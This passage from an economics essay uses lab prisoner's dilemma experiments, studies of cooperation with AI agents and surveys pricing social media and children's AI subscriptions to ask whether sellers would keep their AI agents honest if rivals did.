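| Royal Holloway, no prompting | 29 of 40 | 12 (41%) |
| Royal Holloway, after guessing how others would reply | 27 of 60 | 5 (19%) |
| Royal Holloway, after hearing how others would reply | 26 of 60 | 10 (38%) |
| Zürich | 42 of 96 | 5 (12%) |

The students in the last column defected when they had to go first but would not have taken advantage of a cooperator. An observer who saw only their first moves would have mistaken them for exploiters. The observer would also have misjudged some students who cooperated first, because 18 of the 78 at Royal Holloway and 14 of the 54 in Zürich would have defected on a cooperator. The numbers in each row are small, and the share of misjudged defectors varies a lot between rows, so the table can't give a reliable rate for any other group.

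The three Royal Holloway groups differed in what students had been led to think about before moving first. Without prompting, 27.5 percent cooperated first, although 55 percent of the same students would have returned cooperation. In the second group, the researchers first asked each student to guess how many of the nine others in the session would return cooperation, and paid for accurate guesses. In that group, 55 percent cooperated first. In the third group, the researchers announced the true number, and 57 percent cooperated first. The increase doesn't reveal anyone's type, because selfish students should also be more willing to cooperate first when they expect others to return cooperation. It does show that a decision to defect can depend heavily on what people happen to be thinking about their rivals.

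Students mostly acted on their guesses. All 17 who expected three or fewer of the nine others to return cooperation defected first, and all 13 who expected seven or more cooperated. Ten of the 60 defected even though their guess gave cooperating a higher expected payoff. Six of those ten had guessed four out of nine, where the advantage was only about 1 percent, so a slight dislike of risk would explain their choice.

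Students tended to guess that others would respond as they would themselves, which psychologists call the *consensus effect*. In the Zürich results, conditional cooperators put the chance that a stranger would return cooperation at 67 percent on average, and unconditional defectors put it at 35 percent. The true rate was 47 percent.

The consensus effect explains why the students who were greedy in the second move were also more fearful in the first. In the version published in 2014, Blanco and colleagues conclude that the two moves are linked mainly through beliefs. When students knew the true number of cooperators, those who would return cooperation were still somewhat more likely to cooperate first, but this link was statistically weak (p = 0.063).

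The effect also complicates the previous section's remedy of having an app record what its users expect of rivals. Ben is likely to expect bluffing because he bluffs, and he would report that expectation sincerely. If asked why he uses an aggressive agent, he might well say that everyone else does, as Ana would. A low p therefore isn't evidence that fear drives a person.

### When defecting pays more

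In the Royal Holloway game, returning cooperation cost £3. Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied this cost and other conditions with participants in Britain and the United States. Fewer people returned cooperation when it cost them more. The first mover's choice still influenced second movers more than any of these conditions, which Clark and Sefton take as a sign that people were reciprocating rather than being generous to everyone. Cooperation also fell as people repeated the game.

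A simple model shows why the shares move. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal results, and that someone who ends up ahead loses some amount β for each pound of the lead. A second mover who defects on a cooperator at Royal Holloway gets £17 while the other gets £7, so the lead is £10 and the result is worth 17 − 10β. Cooperation leads to equal shares worth 14. The student cooperates if

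14 > 17 − 10β

so β must be above 0.3. If the temptation payoff were £20 and nothing else changed, the lead would be £13, and the condition would become 14 > 20 − 13β, or β above roughly 0.46. Everyone with a β between 0.3 and 0.46 would switch from cooperating to defecting.

Such a person has assurance preferences when aggression pays little extra and dilemma preferences when it pays much more, without any change of character. So the strategy method identifies a person's type only for the game they played. We can't assume that the share of each type measured in a laboratory, where aggression pays an extra £3, holds in a market where it might pay thousands. If improvements in AI made bluffing agents much more profitable, some people in the market with preferences like Ana's would come to have preferences like Ben's.

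The model explains the rest of the data less well. Under the model, if everyone had accurate beliefs, people who dislike being ahead would tend to cooperate less as first movers, because they would probably also dislike being behind. Neither experiment found this. But the general point doesn't depend on the model. In some people, a fixed dislike of cheating a cooperator would also outweigh a gain of £3 but not a gain of £6.

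The reply to cooperation also shows only whether the greed gap is above or below zero. Someone who would pay £3.01 to avoid cheating gives the same answer as someone who would pay £300. To measure the gap, researchers can ask for a price in each situation instead of a choice, as in the study of AI subscriptions for children described later.

The method also works in larger groups. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) used it in a public goods game, in which each group member decides how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Participants stated how much they would pay in for each average amount the others might give, and many gave more when the others gave more. Miettinen and colleagues used a similar design. The public goods game fits a website with many sellers better than the two-player game does, because it can show how people respond when only some of their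 rivals hold back.

### Cold answers and confused ones

People may choose differently when the rival's move is real. They may feel less anger at a rival who cheats, or less gratitude to one who takes a risk, if the move is only a possibility on a screen. Miettinen and colleagues cite an experiment by Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness (2000) that compared the two procedures and found no statistically significant difference in how often people cooperated conditionally. They add that other researchers have found such differences in other settings, and refer to a 2011 survey by Brandts and Charness.

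This worry is less serious for AI agents than for most uses of the method, because a principal who writes instructions does decide in advance. "Be straight with them unless they start bluffing" is a strategy in Selten's sense, and the agent carries it out, perhaps while the principal isn't watching. The cold answer is then the actual decision. The principal may later change it, however, since meeting a tough opponent made people in the experiments by Mell and colleagues more willing to authorise deception.

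Playing in sequence also matters because a first mover who cooperates takes a visible risk, and the second mover may feel that this deserves something in return. Sellers on the bicycle website normally set their agents without seeing what the others have chosen, so they may give an honest rival less credit than an honest first mover gets in the laboratory. If so, the game overstates how many people would be restrained among restrained rivals. But a second mover might feel less grateful if they suspected that the first mover had cooperated out of self-interest, expecting cooperation in return.

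A more basic objection is that people who return cooperation might not have understood that defecting pays more. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues raised this objection to public goods experiments in 2016. They had people play with computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity, and found the same types of player as in games with humans, including people who matched the computers' contributions. They concluded that many apparent conditional cooperators had misunderstood how to earn the most money, and that the usual test questions at the start of an experiment didn't prevent this misunderstanding.

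Public goods games are easy to misunderstand. In a typical four-player version, each token in the pot becomes 1.5 tokens, which the group divides equally, so players have to work out that contributing one token gets them 0.375 back. The second mover's choice in the dilemma is simpler because it only requires seeing that 17 is more than 14.

The replies to defection help show how much confusion there might be. Suppose some students don't understand the game and answer at random, so that half of them cooperate with a defector. In Zürich 16 percent of students cooperated with a defector, so at most about 31 percent could have been answering at random. Random answers could therefore account for at most 16 points of the 47 percent who returned cooperation. In the earlier experiments that Blanco and colleagues cite, no more than 6 percent of second movers cooperated with a defector, so random answers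 could account for no more than about 6 points there. The calculation misses people who are consistently confused, for instance because they believe that matching the other player earns the most.

There is other evidence that people understood the payoffs. At Royal Holloway, nearly all first moves fitted the student's own guess about what the others would do, which would be unlikely if many had misread the payoffs. Clark and Sefton found that people responded to the cost of cooperating, so at least some of them had noticed it. Some cooperative replies may still have been mistakes, so an experiment with users of AI agents would benefit from asking people what they would earn from each choice.

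Habit could also explain why people match a computer's generosity. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, put forward by the psychologist David Rand and colleagues, people learn to cooperate in daily life and often do so automatically in new situations. Someone acting on this habit could still work out the payoffs correctly if asked. Among users of AI agents, those who are confused may become more selfish with experience, while those acting on habit may go on treating a well-behaved machine as they would a well-behaved neighbour.

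### Machines that cooperate

Replies to a human don't settle this, because people can return cooperation for several reasons. Miettinen and colleagues compared six models of what people care about and counted how many of the 96 students each could fit. A model in which people maximise only their own earnings fitted 28 percent, and Fehr and Schmidt's model fitted 60 percent. Three others each fitted 82 or 83 percent. In one, people care about total earnings and about whoever earns least, unless they themselves are behind. In another, they also respond to how the other player has behaved. In the last, called *Homo moralis*, they give some weight to what would happen if everybody acted as they do, an idea from Kant.

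These motives lead to similar behaviour towards another student but could lead to different behaviour towards a machine. If people care about who earns what, it matters whether anyone receives the machine's winnings. If they repay kindness, it matters whether they think a machine's cooperation is kind. If they follow a rule about how everybody should act, it may matter only whether they think the rule covers machines.

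*Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas and a new game about reciprocity with either a human or an AI partner. People trusted the AI partners but cooperated less with them than with humans. The difference seems to lie in the greed gap, since people were readier to take advantage of a partner they expected to behave well. Mistrust would instead have lowered p and made people cautious. Someone could have assurance preferences towards human rivals and dilemma preferences towards machines. The pattern isn't universal, since in two such games run in the United States and Japan, Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

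A machine may even get less cooperation by being reliably nice. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played a game with AI agents built on language models and given selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as often as they do with other people. These agents sometimes broke promises they had made before the game, as human players did, but still established cooperation as the norm. People may have held back from the selfish agents out of fear, but that can't easily explain why the cooperative agents did worse than the fair ones. People may have seen the cooperative agents as safe to exploit.

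More recent experiments have found less of this "machine penalty". In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas without a fixed end. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and some of these could chat with it before the first round of each game or before every round. Another group played against a human and could chat before every round. People who could chat with the AI cooperated no less than those who played against a human, but the two groups used different strategies. Those playing against a human tended to reciprocate, while those who could chat with the AI tended to cooperate whatever it did.

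That looks like the opposite of exploitation, but repeated play makes it hard to interpret. A person who cheats in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in the next, so even someone with dilemma preferences has reason to cooperate while the game seems likely to continue. The AI also began by cooperating and rarely defected first, which gave people little to react to. The experiment therefore shows that ongoing dealings with a cooperative machine can go well, but it doesn't show whether anyone's greed gap would be positive or negative in a single deal.

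*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports another experiment, which tested the effect of labelling a player as an AI rather than a human. Each group had three humans and a computer-controlled player. Some groups were told that this player was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The computer always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Among the 236 people in the final sample, contributions were almost the same under both labels, and an equivalence test indicated that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens.

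The participants saw only the group's total after each round, so they could not tell what the fourth player had given. Its strategy made no significant difference either. Anyone who gave less to exploit the AI would also have taken money from two other people. The researchers say their result may hold only where people can't trace contributions to individuals. They contrast it with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people believed all their partners were machines and cooperated less.

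After the ten rounds, the participants predicted what somebody they took to be a member of their group would do in a single prisoner's dilemma, then played it with that person. Nearly half, under both labels, predicted cooperation and cooperated. Only between one and two in ten predicted cooperation and then defected. This comes closer to the all-restrained case, because it separates people who expected restraint from people who didn't. But a person who predicts cooperation may think it only 55 percent likely, and the strategy method would have removed that doubt.

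The experiments disagree partly because people interact with the machine under different conditions. In a mixed group, a person also plays with humans and can't single out the AI. In a repeated game with GPT-5.2, a person who cheats may lose out in later rounds. Neither constraint applies when a person meets a machine once, knows that it will cooperate and can gain by cheating it. The evidence for exploitation is stronger in that case, at least in the United States, but we can infer little from it about how people treat machines that work for somebody.

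### When somebody is behind the machine

The money Ben's agent earns goes to Ben, so a buyer who outwits the agent takes money from him, as does a rival seller who lies to its customers. People who treat machines worse because nobody is hurt don't have that excuse here.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in Osaka to test whether this matters. In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or reject. After a rejection, the second player made an offer, and after a second rejection, the first player made a final one. If the second player rejected that too, both got nothing. At each new stage, the first player's points fell to 60 percent of their previous value and the second player's to 40 percent. Players were paid for one round, picked at random.

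The first player has most of the power in this game. If both players are purely selfish, the first could take all 100 points at the final stage, but the delay would reduce their value to 36. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 points at the middle stage, which would also be worth 36 to the first player, and would keep 40, worth 16 after the delay. So the first player needs to offer only 16 at the start. A higher offer must come from another motive, such as a sense of fairness or the fear that an insulted opponent will refuse.

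Some participants bargained with another participant and others with an AI agent based on GPT. In a third version, the AI's earnings could affect another participant's payment. People offered more to a human than to an AI, and their offers to the AI were not significantly higher in the third version. They were about as willing to accept unfair offers from an AI as from a human, but more willing if the AI's earnings could go to a person.

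Of all these experiments, this last version is the closest to facing a rival who acts through an agent. It suggests that people treat someone's agent somewhat differently from how they would treat the person directly. Having a person behind the machine made no clear difference to how much participants took, but it made them less likely to refuse an unfair offer, a refusal that would have cost that person money. A buyer might likewise tolerate a pushy agent more readily if reminded that it worked for a student saving for rent.

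The results on offers are more relevant to Ben and Ana, since the greed gap is about how much to take from someone who is not taking advantage of you. If people care less about the person behind an agent than about someone they deal with directly, Ana's scruple about cheating an honest seller may weaken when she deals with that seller's agent. Her greed gap could then turn positive, and she would want an aggressive agent even among restrained ones. But the experiment supports this only loosely, because a low offer in a bargaining game isn't a lie. Fu and colleagues also suggest that the first player's strong position may have left little room to show generosity. And offers depend on the fear of refusal, so they don't isolate greed as a second mover's reply does.

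Results from simpler bargaining games point the other way. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ozkes and colleagues in which one player made a single offer and the other could only accept or refuse it. People didn't treat human and algorithmic opponents very differently, but they were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) covers another recent study, of how people respond to a machine that acts for another person. As its title indicates, people trusted less when they knew an AI was involved. If that applied to markets, it would lower p and push people with assurance preferences towards aggression, regardless of any change in the greed gap.

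In Osaka, the researchers decided whether the AI bargained fairly or greedily, and the person who stood to gain from its earnings had no say. Ben does have a say, and when he keeps his agent honest, he gives up sales. That gives people who repay decency something to repay, and the people who replied in the Zürich and Royal Holloway games were responding to a decision of that kind. For Ana to repay it, she would have to know that Ben had made that choice, and that the agent wasn't polite simply because its maker had built it that way.

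## Students pricing their social media accounts

Researchers can also measure the size of the greed gap by asking for prices instead of choices. The closest existing example comes from social media, which many people use while wishing that nobody did. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, both when their fellow students would stay and when they might leave too. The study was published under the same title in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

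Staying on the app corresponds to using an aggressive agent, and leaving corresponds to using a restrained one. A student may stay only because everyone else is there, as Ana would, or may want the app even if everyone else left, as Ben would.

### Getting an honest price

People who expect to haggle ask for more than the least they would accept. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method that avoids this problem. In the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, a person states the lowest payment they would accept for giving something up, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is above the stated price, the person gives the thing up and receives the full offer. Otherwise they keep it and receive nothing. The stated price determines whether a deal happens, but not the amount paid.

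Suppose four weeks of TikTok are worth $50 to a student. If she claims to need $80 and the computer draws $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she claims to need only $30 and the computer draws $40, she gives up the app for $10 less than it is worth to her. She avoids both mistakes by saying $50.

Few people can name such a figure unprompted, so the researchers worked it out from a series of choices (a price list). They offered each student a sum between $0 and $200 to leave the app. If the student accepted, that sum became the upper limit on their price, and if not, it became the lower limit. The next offer was halfway between the two limits. After at most six choices, the researchers had narrowed the price to a $20 range, and they recorded its midpoint. They recorded −$10 for students who would leave for nothing and $210 for those who turned down $200.

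Students first practised on a ride-sharing app. After each set of choices, they saw the price their answers implied, and those who disagreed with it could answer again. The researchers excluded anyone who still disagreed or failed an attention check. They also tested whether students understood how asking for more money would affect their chance of being paid, and 87 percent did.

### Three prices for the same app

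Each user gave three prices, which are easier to follow with names.

The *solo price* is the payment a student wanted for leaving while everyone else stayed. The researchers told students that they would make a real offer to one person at each university, and would check that person's profile and screenshots of app use.

For the *follow price*, each student stated the payment they would need to join a mass deactivation, given that all the other participants had also been asked to leave. The deactivation would go ahead if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of the students at the university. The researchers would then ask every participant to leave in return for money, and they told students to expect about 90 percent to comply.

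For the *group price*, students imagined deciding for everyone. One participant, picked at random, would either leave things as they were or deactivate every participant's account, including their own. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for the loss. Students first chose with no money for themselves at stake. Those who chose deactivation then chose between deactivating all the accounts and receiving a sum of money while everybody stayed on. A student who turned down the money was in effect paying to have everybody leave.

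The group price could therefore be negative, but the solo and follow prices could not. Anyone can leave an app for free, so nobody would pay researchers to do it, but one person can't make a whole group deactivate. The researchers also prevented the chosen student from cheating by making the deactivation end for everyone if that student went back to the app.

The same researchers ran the survey with navigation apps such as Google Maps, where being left out should matter much less. These are the average prices for four weeks. A minus sign means users would pay.

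| Price | TikTok (371 users) | Instagram (235 users) | Maps (272 users) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | $55 | $47 | $49 | P − S, the fear gap |
| Follow | $39 | $37 | $41 | T − R, the greed gap |
| Group | −$24 | −$6 | $17 | P − R |

The last column follows from what each student would give up. A student who leaves alone goes from P, where everybody uses the app, to S, where only he is missing. If the others have left, he can stay on without them (T) or follow them (R). A group exit takes him from P to R.

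If R is set at zero, the three prices give a value for every outcome. For TikTok, T is 39, P is −24 and S is −79. For Instagram, they are 37, −6 and −53. Both apps have the dilemma ordering. For maps, T is 41, P is 17 and S is −32, which is the deadlock ordering. People want the app whatever others do, and are glad that everybody has it.

The maps result also changes how to read the TikTok and Instagram figures. A map is about as useful when nobody else has one, so its users have a positive greed gap without wanting to get ahead of anyone. A positive follow price shows that a person would keep a product when others give it up, but the reason could be pleasure, habit or usefulness. Maps users also named a group price $32 below their solo price. The researchers suggest that some people dislike big technology companies, or dislike seeing others on their phones. If the same dislike lowered Instagram's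 group price, it could account for $32 of the $53 difference between its solo and group prices, leaving about $21 specific to social media.

### What the averages leave out

The averages fit the dilemma ordering, but they could do so even if few individual students did, so the shares of students are more informative. On TikTok, 92 percent of users wanted payment to leave alone, and 72 percent still wanted payment to leave when the others did. On Instagram the figures were 86 and 69 percent. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everybody to leave.

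Roughly seven in ten users had a positive greed gap, as far as the follow price measures it, and about three in ten would have left without payment if the others did. The share with assurance preferences is smaller than three in ten, because some of those users would have left without payment even if the others had stayed. To classify a student, a researcher needs all three of that student's prices.

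Bursztyn and colleagues had planned to make this count. The study's entry in the American Economic Association's registry of trials (Bursztyn 2025) lists two planned outcomes for the Instagram and maps survey. One is the share of people in a "coordination problem", who have a positive solo price and a negative group price. The other is the share in a "prisoner's dilemma", who also have a positive follow price. The 2024 manuscript and its appendix report neither share. They compare the solo and follow prices person by person, but not the follow and group prices. The registry entry lists no public data, so outsiders can't easily do the count.

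The published shares imply that between 20 and 26 percent of students would leave TikTok only if the others left. On their own, 92 percent wanted payment to leave, while 28 percent wanted none to leave once others had, so at least 20 percent must belong to both groups. The upper limit comes from the 8 percent who would have left on their own for nothing. Only 6 percent asked for more to leave after others than to leave on their own, so at least 2 percent must have been willing to leave for nothing in both cases. Subtracting them from the 28 percent leaves at most 26 percent. The same reasoning gives limits for the other types.

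| What the student would do | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Stay if others stay, follow them if they leave | 20–26% | 17–23% |
| Stay either way, but prefer that everyone leaves (dilemma) | 26–60% | 9–46% |
| Stay either way, and prefer that everyone stays (deadlock) | 6–40% | 17–54% |

The students in the top row have assurance preferences if they also prefer everybody leaving to everybody staying. The ranges in the other rows are so wide that even the most common type is uncertain, especially on Instagram. The missing tally would resolve this uncertainty for the students in the sample.

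The researchers also asked students to rank three situations: everyone at the university leaves, only they leave, or nobody leaves. Everyone leaving was the most common first choice, picked by 40 percent of TikTok users and 49 percent of Instagram users. The ranking can't separate assurance from dilemma preferences because it left out staying on after everyone else had left (T). About three in ten students put leaving alone first, though only 8 percent of TikTok users and 14 percent of Instagram users would do it without payment. The researchers suggest that students may have answered differently because the ranking had no money at stake and no four-week limit.

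### A trap with two explanations

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) defines a trap as a product that people feel pressured to use because others use it, but wish did not exist. In terms of payoffs, R > P > S. Ana and Ben would both fit this definition because it does not mention T.

The researchers' accounts of the trap have varied on this point. In an interview for Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can't* (2023), Bursztyn said that people can't quit alone but would be better off if they could coordinate and stop together. A draft by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) from the same month describes the trap as a coordination failure, though a footnote also calls it a form of prisoner's dilemma. In the draft's payoff table, two consumers both use the product and would both be better off if neither did.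 The draft leaves open whether one of them would still use it if the other stopped, which is the difference between Ana and Ben.

By 2024 they were more doubtful about coordination. In the manuscript they argue that a way to coordinate people might not end the trap on its own, because using the app may be the better choice whatever others do. They suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few on campus who still see the new trends, while others may want the app for information and like it better with fewer acquaintances on it.

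The students' stated motives alone would have suggested that fear kept them on the apps. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it. Fear of missing out came up in 76 percent of answers about Instagram and 40 percent of those about TikTok, which sounds like Ana's reason. But when fellow students were also going to receive an offer to leave, the average price fell by only 21 percent for Instagram and 29 percent for TikTok. People can sincerely name fear as their reason and still want to keep the product once much of the danger has gone. The TikTok users also gave reasons that don't depend on what friends do, such as addiction (33 percent) and entertainment (31 percent).

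*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a later challenge at the University of Chicago, in which more than 800 undergraduates, almost 11 percent of the total, agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks and uploaded screenshots to prove it. Joining is better evidence of assurance preferences than a vote for a ban, because a student with dilemma preferences would rather stay out while others join. But some students may have wanted help with their own habit, and an hour a day is far from leaving. The study used data from Nomo, a company Bursztyn founded and runs, which organises collective breaks from social media.

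### Only part of the network leaves

The follow price applied to a situation far from the all-restrained case. Only participants at the student's own university would receive the request, some of them would refuse, and friends elsewhere would keep posting.

A rough estimate of the average price once all of a user's friends had left depends on how many friends the exit removed. Instagram users estimated that 60 percent of their mutual friends on the app were college students. If all of these attended the user's own university, the researchers recruited exactly two-thirds of the students there, and nine in ten recruits left, then 36 percent of the user's friends would be gone. The exit lowered the average price by $10, so if the price kept falling at the same rate, it would be about $19 once every friend had left. But many college friends attend other universities. If the exit removed only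 a fifth of a user's friends, the same calculation would bring the price to zero by the time every friend had left, and the average greed gap would disappear.

Nobody knows whether the price falls in a straight line as more friends leave. It might level off well above zero, because a person who watches strangers' videos loses little when they go. Still, probably more than three in ten students would leave if everyone else really did.

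The follow price also includes the bother of uploading screenshots, which has nothing to do with wanting the app. The median follow price for Instagram was between $0 and $20, so a few dollars of bother could have led some students to ask for payment when they would otherwise have followed without it.

The starting offer also affected students' answers. For most users, the researchers started the follow-price questions at either the top or the bottom of the range the student had given for leaving alone, chosen at random. TikTok users whose questions started $20 higher gave follow prices about $9 higher. Correcting for this among the 240 affected users lowered the average follow price from $50 to $32 and raised the share who would leave for nothing from 9 to 24 percent. Applied to all 371 TikTok users, the correction would raise the share of followers from 28 to about 37 percent. The correction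 is imprecise, though, and it made almost no difference for Instagram.

The averages are also too high because students could not name a negative follow price. A student who would be glad to leave with the others counts as −$10, no matter how much they would value leaving. This alone is unlikely to have changed the sign of either average. The TikTok average would reach zero only if the 28 percent who would follow for nothing valued doing so at about $150 each. For Instagram, the figure is about $130.

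The effect of the choice of sample is harder to judge. The students came from a recruiting company's panel, and 72 percent of the users among them were women. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join a deactivation study. Those who refused probably valued the apps more, which suggests that the greed gap is larger among users in general. But 41 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they didn't want to be without their account while their friends were still on it. They feared leaving alone, so people with assurance preferences may have been especially likely to refuse.

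The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers didn't recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. They acknowledge that their instructions, which suggested it was likely, may have come close to deception. Instagram users thought, on average, that it had a 45 percent chance of happening. This doubt matters less than Ana's doubt about a promise that her rivals are restrained. The follow price would take effect only if the deactivation went ahead, so a student who thought it unlikely still had no reason to misstate the price. But that student also had less reason to think carefully about the price, and might have doubted that the others would really stay away.

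### A bluff is not an app

Social media apps are network goods, meaning that people gain more from using them when others use them too. This is why the follow price was lower than the solo price. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found the same effect just before a threatened American ban on TikTok in January 2025. They asked 900 young TikTok users to price Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat, both if they alone gave up TikTok and if everybody lost it. Some people valued the other app more if everybody lost TikTok, and some valued it less. The first group was larger by 25 percentage points for Instagram, 16 for YouTube and 15.5 for Snapchat. People seem to have expected their friends, or the makers of videos they liked, to move to the other apps.

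An aggressive agent may work the other way round. Buyers who have never met a phantom bidder are likely to believe the first one they hear about, while buyers in a market full of bluffs ignore the same claim. Suppose a seller earns 100 euros a week if he alone bluffs, 60 if nobody bluffs, 20 if everybody does and 10 if he alone is honest. His greed gap is 40 euros and his fear gap is 10, so he would want more money to give up his agent's bluffs in an honest market than in a crooked one. The bicycle market described earlier is closer to the app, with a fear gap of 40 euros and a greed gap of 20. Which kind of market is more common depends on how quickly buyers learn to distrust what agents tell them.

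This affects how many people would show restraint if their rivals did. An app loses value as people leave it, which helps give the remaining users a reason to leave too. But bluffing may become more rewarding when rivals stop doing it, and then only something like Ana's scruple would keep a seller from bluffing.

Social media also has a competitive side, which is more like haggling between agents. The UNSW BusinessThink article *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* contrasts coordination tools such as Slack, which benefit their users, with platforms where people compete for likes and followers in a "rat race". Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans in September 2023 to look for the same pattern in luxury goods. Among owners of luxury brands, 44 percent would prefer a world without those brands, as would 69 percent of people who owned none. Among iPhone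 owners, 91 percent would prefer a new model every other year instead of every year.

These goods may be better stand-ins for aggressive agents, since part of a luxury watch's appeal is that other people don't have one. But the survey asked only whether people would prefer the goods to exist, which compares P with R. An owner who wishes luxury watches had never existed might still want to be the only person wearing one.

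The students also had less reason for restraint than a seller would. A student who stays on Instagram after classmates have left takes almost nothing from them, while a lone bluffer takes customers from honest sellers. The classmates would have left because researchers paid them, so a student would have had no sacrifice to reciprocate. A seller whose rivals turn down profitable lies has more to reciprocate, and might follow them even where a student would ask for $39 to follow classmates.

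## Parents buying AI for their children

Teenagers compete for grades and university places, so a parent deciding whether to give a child AI for homework is in a position more like Ana's than that of the students who priced TikTok. The parent may want AI because other children have it, or because it would put the child ahead if other children didn't have it. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by five economists including three from the social media study, puts prices on this choice through experiments with about 2,000 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

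Here, buying AI for a child corresponds to choosing an aggressive agent, and not buying it corresponds to choosing a restrained one. The comparison is loose because help with homework hurts classmates only to the extent that students are graded relative to one another.

### One subscription, four prices

The researchers offered parents a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, the paid version of Anthropic's AI model, worth $60. They call it "unrestricted" because it will give answers outright, while AI tutors are built to help students solve problems themselves. Each parent stated the most they would pay in each of four cases, where 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred would then receive either the subscription or a sum of money, under the same Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism used with the students.

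In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price rose by $1.83 for every 10 points of peer use. It rose by more than 60 percent, or about $11, from the lowest scenario to the highest.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), the working paper for the study, reports an average of $22.88 across all four scenarios among parents who read no warning about AI. This average and the slope determine a straight line.

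| Other teenagers using AI | Average price on the line |
|---|---|
| 0% (extrapolated) | $14 |
| 20% | $17 |
| 40% | $21 |
| 60% | $25 |
| 80% | $28 |
| 100% (extrapolated) | $32 |

No parent priced the top or bottom row. If the line also holds for those rows, the top row gives the greed gap and the bottom row gives the fear gap, before subtracting the cost of the subscription. Both gaps are positive, and the fear gap is more than twice as large.

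People may write rising numbers simply because they see four boxes side by side. The researchers therefore ran a version in which 186 parents each saw only one scenario. Those who saw the 20 percent scenario offered $17.98 on average, and those who saw the 80 percent scenario offered $26.02. The difference is $8, compared with $11 when parents saw all four scenarios. Extending a line through the two averages to zero percent gives an offer of about $15.

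### What a warning changed

Before naming their prices, all the parents in the main experiment read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. About half, chosen at random, also read that high school students given GPT for a semester later scored nearly 20 percent lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. On average, the parents who read this second finding came to believe that AI damages such skills, while the others continued to believe that it improves them.

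The warning lowered the average price by only 36 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.747). But it raised the share of parents who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, from 44 to 57 percent.

Parents who had just learned of a harm to their own child would, oddly, pay the same as before. In the researchers' model, two effects can cancel out. AI reduces a child's skill, but if it also makes everyone else less skilled, and skills are worth more among skilled people, then the child's own loss matters less. An exact cancellation would be quite a coincidence, though, and the warning did reduce demand in other versions of the experiment. Among 999 parents who had not first read about the benefits, it cut the average price they offered by $4.22. It also made them less responsive to peers, as their price rose by about $1.40 for each 10-point increase in peer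 use, instead of $2.10. A stronger warning, which added a policy report on the risks of AI in education, lowered demand too. In every version, parents still offered more when more of their children's peers used AI.

Some parents surveyed outside the experiment also worry about AI but want their children to use it. RAND's *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (2026) uses nationally representative samples, including about 1,000 American parents. Education Week's *Do Parents Encourage Kids to Use AI for Schoolwork?* (2026) reports from the same research that 53 percent of parents who think AI undermines critical thinking still encourage their children to use it. RAND did not ask what those parents would do if other children stopped using AI, so they could have either assurance or dilemma preferences.

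### How far it resembles a prisoner's dilemma

Bursztyn and colleagues write that the setting "resembles a prisoner's dilemma". They argue that parents would rather no child used unrestricted AI at school, but that each has an incentive to allow it "when others do". An incentive to allow it when others do means that P is above S, which is also true of Ana. In a prisoner's dilemma, each parent must also have an incentive to allow it when no other child uses AI.

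The formal model in the working paper allows parents to have either dilemma or assurance preferences. In the model, AI gives a child a short-run gain in school, which grows as more classmates use it, and a long-run loss of skill. A parent is in a "rat race" if AI is worth its price given what others do, but she would prefer a world without it. This definition compares P with S and R with P, but does not involve T, her payoff when only her child uses AI. She has dilemma preferences if the short-run gain outweighs the long-run loss and the price even when no other child uses AI, and assurance preferences if it outweighs them only when enough others do.

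It is also doubtful that most parents put R above P, since only 44 percent of those who read no warning wanted a world in which no student used AI. A parent who would pay for AI whatever others do, and is glad that other children have it, has deadlock preferences, like the typical user of a map app. Preferences also vary by product. In a separate experiment with 202 parents, 56 percent would ban Photomath, which solves maths problems for the student, but only 39 percent would ban Khanmigo, a structured tutor. Demand for both rose with peer use at a similar rate.

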